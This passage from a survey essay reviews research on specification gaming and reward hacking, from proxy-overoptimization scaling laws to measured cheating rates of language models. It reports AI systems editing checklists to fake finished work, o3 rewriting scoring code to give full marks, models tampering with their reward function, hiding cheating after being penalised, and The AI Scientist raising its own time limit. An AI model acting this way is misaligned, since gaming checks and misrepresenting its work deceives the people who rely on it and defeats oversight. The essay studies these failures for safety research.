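A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely a search is to find it. In the example, a robot that fully maximizes V cleans the attic and the bedroom every day. At worst, the kitchen stays dirty and the owner still gets 2 of the possible 3. The definition also counts pairs that pose no practical concern. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would have enormous true value and no proxy value, but it will not discover how to do this while learning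 to wash dishes.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that by 2022 people had usually been able to avoid the problem with some care. They also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even slightly wrong rewards could be catastrophic if capable systems tend to seek power, which they say nobody has yet established rigorously. The theorem does rule out finding a simplified reward that is safe under any amount of optimization. To learn how often a search reaches a bad policy, and how bad that policy is, researchers have to run searches and measure the results.

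### How one review weighed the evidence

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, Hadshar (2023) examines two claims in the argument that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The first is that capable systems will develop goals at odds with people's, through specification gaming or in other ways. The second is that some of these systems will try to gain and keep power in ways that their designers did not intend. Hadshar does not assess whether such power-seeking would disempower humanity. She judges the evidence for specification gaming to be strong, and the evidence for an existential risk from misaligned power-seeking to be "concerning but inconclusive".

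The strong rating applies to the claim that gaming happens and will continue to some degree. Hadshar considers it unclear whether gaming will ever be severe enough to threaten humanity, and notes that no known case had been catastrophic. Most of the clear examples came from toy environments such as CoastRunners. To cause large-scale harm, a flaw would have to be subtle enough that people still used the system where the stakes were high, yet lead to extreme behaviour once they did. A flaw that meets one of these requirements is less likely to meet the other. The best-known exploits are far from subtle, since anyone who watches the CoastRunners boat for a minute can see that something is wrong.

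One of Hadshar's examples comes closer to meeting it. A health-care screening system learned to predict the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system did nothing visibly bizarre, and its cost predictions could be accurate. The case involved real patients, but it does not show a strong search discovering a strange solution, because the proxy was already wrong for ordinary patients.

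The review's database of evidence draws heavily on Krakovna's list, so its favourable verdict on specification gaming rests partly on the same anecdotes. Hadshar also interviewed six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk, and acknowledges that none was a sceptic. The review predates the reasoning models that began exploiting their specifications in late 2024, so its description of the evidence as mostly toy examples reflects what was known in 2023.

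Several of the researchers said that experimental evidence was only a small part of why they worried about power-seeking. Another, Krakovna, gave it more weight. She put theoretical arguments at perhaps 60 percent of her reasons and empirical examples at 40 percent, but said she was more or less making up the numbers.

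## Whether stronger optimizers game their objectives more

The argument from the anecdotes to catastrophe depends on gaming getting worse as optimizers get stronger. "Stronger" can mean that a search puts more effort into the same proxy, that the learner is more capable, or that the system has a wider range of actions, such as editing files instead of only steering a boat. These tend to grow together in practice, but experiments can vary them separately, and the results are mixed.

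### More search against a fixed proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens to the goal as a search pushes a proxy higher. They studied language models that learn from human preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a neural network with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true value, U. They used this network to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller networks, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. The smaller networks were the proxies, and their scores were V.

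They optimized the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest V. In the other experiments, reinforcement learning changed the language model itself. To measure how far the search had moved from the original model, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

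d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

As d grew, V kept rising, but U rose at first and then fell. These curves fitted U well:

best-of-n sampling: U = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: U = d(α − β ln d).

U is zero for the original model. The constant α reflects how much the first steps of optimization gain, and β reflects how quickly further steps undo the gain. In best-of-n sampling, U peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

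| Answers to choose from | d | True value U |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy would rate the best of 22,000 answers well above the best of six, but the judge would find them equally good.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 was a successful prediction. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling did, both to improve U and to make it worse, so d is not a common scale for different kinds of search.

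Bell-curve noise in the proxy would only have slowed U's rise, so Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond a certain length.

OpenAI had already seen an extreme version of this by accident. Dharna and colleagues recount that Paul Christiano's team optimized a GPT model too hard against a proxy for positive sentiment, and the model steered every story in the test towards a wedding party. Christiano guessed that the proxy rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. The anecdote shows what too much optimization can do, while the measured curve also shows that a moderate amount helps.

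The experiment defines the judge's scores as the truth, but human judges can approve the wrong thing, as they did with the claw in front of the camera. Human judges would add a second gap, between what they choose and what they want, which the curve doesn't measure.

Later work suggests that the curve also applies to other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate proxy network. The reinforcement-learning curve still fit, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The paper measured true value by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

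One remedy is to stop near the peak, but finding the peak requires a way to measure U. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak's position must depend on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on, and asks how far one should optimize with a given number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

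More search can also uncover an exploit without further training. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave several OpenAI models a task that earned a high reward only if the model edited a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed the model its reward after each attempt, asked it to reflect and let it try again, it edited the checklist in 2 percent of 512 series of attempts.

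Zero cases in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03 percent, which is too low for a handful of extra tries to explain the increase, so the feedback must have helped. More capable models found the exploit sooner and more often, in up to 97 percent of series, although the most capable ones had only 32 series each. Honest work could not earn a high reward in this task, so we can infer little from these rates about tasks that a model can complete properly. The results still show that a test with single attempts can miss behaviour that appears once a model can learn from its score.

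### Larger networks and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the proxies fixed and mainly varied the learners. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward and scored the results by the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

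| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | – |
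| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the network controlled a car that was joining a highway, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged, which slowed the others slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one waiting. If it merges and everyone then drives at 18 metres per second, the average is 18. If it stays put and the others drive at 20, the average is 19, but one driver never gets to work. (The speeds are invented.)

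Pan and colleagues call a sudden drop of this kind a phase transition. Such transitions are a problem for anyone who extrapolates from small systems to larger ones, because the behaviour changes with little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but every reported detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

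The researchers wrote all nine rewards to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often gaming happens. Whether a result counts as gaming also depends on the choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which most patients would welcome. This counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as cost, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. The traffic results, in which a car never leaves the ramp, are better evidence because nobody wants that outcome.

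Most of the proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even at the end of training, yet the true reward could still fall. A designer who checked only for this correlation could therefore have approved most of them. The exception was average speed in the merging task, the most vivid example, which correlated negatively with the true reward.

The effect also depended on how the agent was made stronger. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. With a penalty for shooting, larger networks did well because they flew better and survived longer, which also earned points. Even with this penalty, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of the level.

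Gao and colleagues found no sign that larger language models overoptimize more. They optimized two models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the judge's score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, and the gap between the proxy's score and the judge's was nearly identical. They had expected the larger model to reach its peak sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is evidence against the idea that a larger model always exploits a proxy more.

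### A false Oracle and a false crafting table

Two cases that Dharna and colleagues describe help explain why greater capability can either increase or reduce specification gaming. In the first, researchers trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack using a reward derived from a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. One task was to find the Oracle, a character located between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed, but the new agent appeared to succeed 40 percent of the time.

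The agent had never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, then killed and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen keeps changing appearance, and often one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The reward function relied on what the screen showed, so it counted the task as complete.

No earlier algorithm in this environment had found the exploit. The researchers suspected that the reward from the language model made their agent explore more thoroughly and so encounter rarer parts of the game. This is close to what Krakovna and colleagues had predicted for better algorithms.

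The second case comes from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI trained a model to imitate people playing the game in a very large collection of online videos, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining certain items. A flaw in the game's recipe book let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but without a real table it could not make a wooden pickaxe and go on to better tools.

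Another version of the agent, which had learned only from the first few minutes of people's games, avoided the trap. The researchers thought this was because people reliably craft tables and simple tools in those minutes, so the agent had a stronger habit of crafting them properly. It was better at the skill this task required than the other agent, even though it had seen a much narrower range of play.

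The cases also differ in what the exploit was worth. A false Oracle earned the same reward as a real one and was far easier to reach, so better exploration made gaming more likely. A false crafting table earned a reward once but blocked everything that came after. An agent that could already make real tools scored more by ignoring the flaw, so greater skill at the intended task made gaming less likely.

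### Rates across language models

Since 2025, researchers have counted exploits by language models on defined sets of tasks, providing the rates that the older anecdotes lack. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, covers tests of software development and AI research skills. An early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 percent of its runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and in at least 30 percent on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. The exploits included changing the scoring code and finding stored answers.

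Rates for o3 range from under 1 percent to 100 percent, so a single figure would not mean much. METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench tasks, the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have suggested the idea. Those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

METR's rates are probably too low. It looked for suspicious runs by searching for unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On runs by an older Claude model, the transcript reader found four real cases and the search for high scores found three, with only two in common. Since each method missed cases that the other caught, there were presumably some that both missed.

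*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by using programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model that passes must have cheated. GPT-5, the best performer in the study, cheated on 54.0 percent of one set of impossible tasks based on repairs to real software. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement. Models cheated less on a set of impossible tasks based on self-contained programming problems.

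The link between capability and gaming may partly reflect competence. A weak model can fail to cheat because it cannot write any program that passes the tests, even one designed to cheat. A low rate of gaming therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model would behave well if it were more skilled.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, with eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer-service model might send its rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, and in a third, a data-entry model may make up an answer to a task whose description is missing. Every leading model tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did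 so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 is therefore among the best-behaved models in this comparison, although it was the worst of the Claude models in *ImpossibleBench*. The studies tested different models on different tasks, so a ranking from one may not carry over to the other.

Gaming rates were higher in more capable models overall but fell within the Claude family, so these results do not support a steady rise or fall from one generation of models to the next. The models in all three studies came out in 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the decline in the Claude family may have continued or reversed.

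### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

Training has a clearer effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by using reinforcement learning to train the first to reason. The second model gamed its instructions more in every pair. The increase was 32 percent for the OLMo models, 56 percent for DeepSeek's, and up to 170 percent for the other two pairs. These are relative increases, so a rise of 32 percent would take a rate of 10 percent to 13.2 percent.

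The rate rose by an average of 43 percent in the settings without programming and 301 percent, or roughly fourfold, in those with it. Training for all the second models included mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. The models may have learned to exploit such checks during training, or they may have learned a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations for the leading commercial models because the developers don't publish the training tasks.

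Differences in competence also complicate this comparison. Some of the first models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings, such as data entry, to game anything, so some of the increase comes from models becoming able to exploit flaws. The difference between ability and inclination may not matter much to someone who has to rely on the model, but it matters for the claim that reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to cheat.

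Letting a model reason for longer is more like giving it extra search time. All six models in this part of the study gamed their instructions more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Longer reasoning seems to help a model find an exploit in some cases and reconsider one in others.

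### Instructions not to cheat

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to game the score, which was not possible with the boat or the evolved circuit. METR tried four additions to the prompt for one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to "reward hack" made almost no difference, and it still planned to game the score in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs. With only 20 runs, the true rate behind that result could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

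Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got better results with more specific instructions. When they told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting, the overall rate of gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming ones.

They also gave models an honest alternative to gaming three impossible tasks. When models were told to skip any data-entry task they could not do, made-up answers fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. The same approach helped less with programming. Averaged over the three tasks, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but had no effect on the others or slightly increased their gaming.

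A designer can forbid a specific exploit only after thinking of it, which was also the problem in the older cases. For example, nobody would have thought to tell the NetHack agent not to eat mold. Giving the model an honest alternative to cheating is more practical, because the designer doesn't need to know how the model might cheat.

### A wider range of actions

Pan and colleagues rounded cars' accelerations to coarser or finer steps in a traffic simulation. With finer control, the agent earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. A system that writes and runs code has far more freedom, because it may be able to alter the program that calculates its score.

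Krakovna said around the start of 2020 that she knew of no agent that had gained control of its reward channel, and she thought this was probably because agents at the time had too few actions available. An arguable earlier exception is the GenProg program that deleted the files containing the correct answers, although that program was produced by random mutation and was not an agent choosing its actions.

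Clearer cases have appeared since then. FunSearch, a DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. In 2023 it produced new results on a long-standing mathematical problem. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that it also found where the computer stored the correct answer used for checking, and changed that memory to make the answer easier to reach. He mentions this as one of several exploits the team saw over time and does not say how often it happened.

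METR saw o3 replace a scoring program with one that always gave full marks. This differs slightly from controlling a reward channel, because o3 was no longer in training and received no reward for its test scores. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat for reward during training and carried the habit over to similar tasks.

To test for tampering, McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on a sequence of tasks that it could game, then gave it access to its own reward function. When the training examples came from repeated attempts with feedback, the model edited the function in rare cases in two of three runs of the experiment. It never did so when the examples came from single attempts. Because the researchers had selected examples of gaming for the model to learn from, the result shows that such training can lead to tampering, but not that ordinary training does.

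Krakovna's remark is out of date, but her explanation has held up well. Systems began to interfere with their scoring once they could write code that ran on the same computer as the scorer.

If that is the reason, developers should be able to prevent tampering by putting the scorer out of reach. AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system for evolving programs with language models, cannot tamper with the function that scores its programs, but it still finds exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts inside the company saw candidate programs that raised the score without doing anything useful, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled.

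Bäuerle and colleagues responded with an interface that lets users test an experiment before starting a full run, while another AI program checks the set-up for known exploits. Eleven outside mathematicians used it for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, which led to new results and several published papers. They routinely diagnosed exploits as they worked. An experiment can involve thousands of calls to a language model over several days, so a missed exploit wastes much more time and computation than it did in a small simulation.

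A system can also change limits that are not part of its score. The AI Scientist, a program that designs and runs machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each run of its code. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which its experiments took too long and it raised the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. Its developers found such attempts easy to spot and fix.

### Which expectations held up

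Stronger searches have found exploits that weaker ones missed in several unrelated settings, from NetHack to the edited checklist. But more capable systems have not always gamed their objectives more. Four of Pan's nine proxies caused no drop in true reward as networks grew, Gao's larger language model exploited its proxy no more than the smaller one, and the newer Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated less than their predecessor. A stronger optimizer's behavior seems to depend on whether the best exploit scores as well as honest success, and on what its developers trained it to do.

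METR's findings on o3 are evidence against the hope that exploits would fade once systems understood what people wanted. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which could not have known that it was gaming anything. After o3 had planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR also raises the possibility that o3 treated the tests as puzzles in which unusual solutions were allowed.

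People who took METR's tests had money at stake, yet METR knows of only one who cheated as the models did. A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late. The human test-takers presumably understood the tasks about as well as o3 did, which suggests that the models cheat more because of what training rewards, not because they lack understanding.

Ngo and colleagues argued that penalizing visible misbehaviour leaves hidden misbehaviour in place, and some experimental evidence now supports this. METR cites OpenAI work in which training a model not to exploit a task sometimes made it cheat in ways that were harder to detect. METR therefore recommends fixing the scoring function when a monitor finds an exploit, instead of punishing the model. This requires someone to recognize the exploit, and METR finds that doing so can already require a person who knows the task to read the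 code closely.

These measurements do not test the expectation of serious harm. METR describes the cheating it saw as relatively benign, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways and o3 openly described what it was doing. It is also unclear whether models would exploit a flaw only when they expected nobody to notice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for signs that models knew they were being tested and found that the models very rarely said so. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and most developers of leading models release only summaries of the models' reasoning, or none of it.
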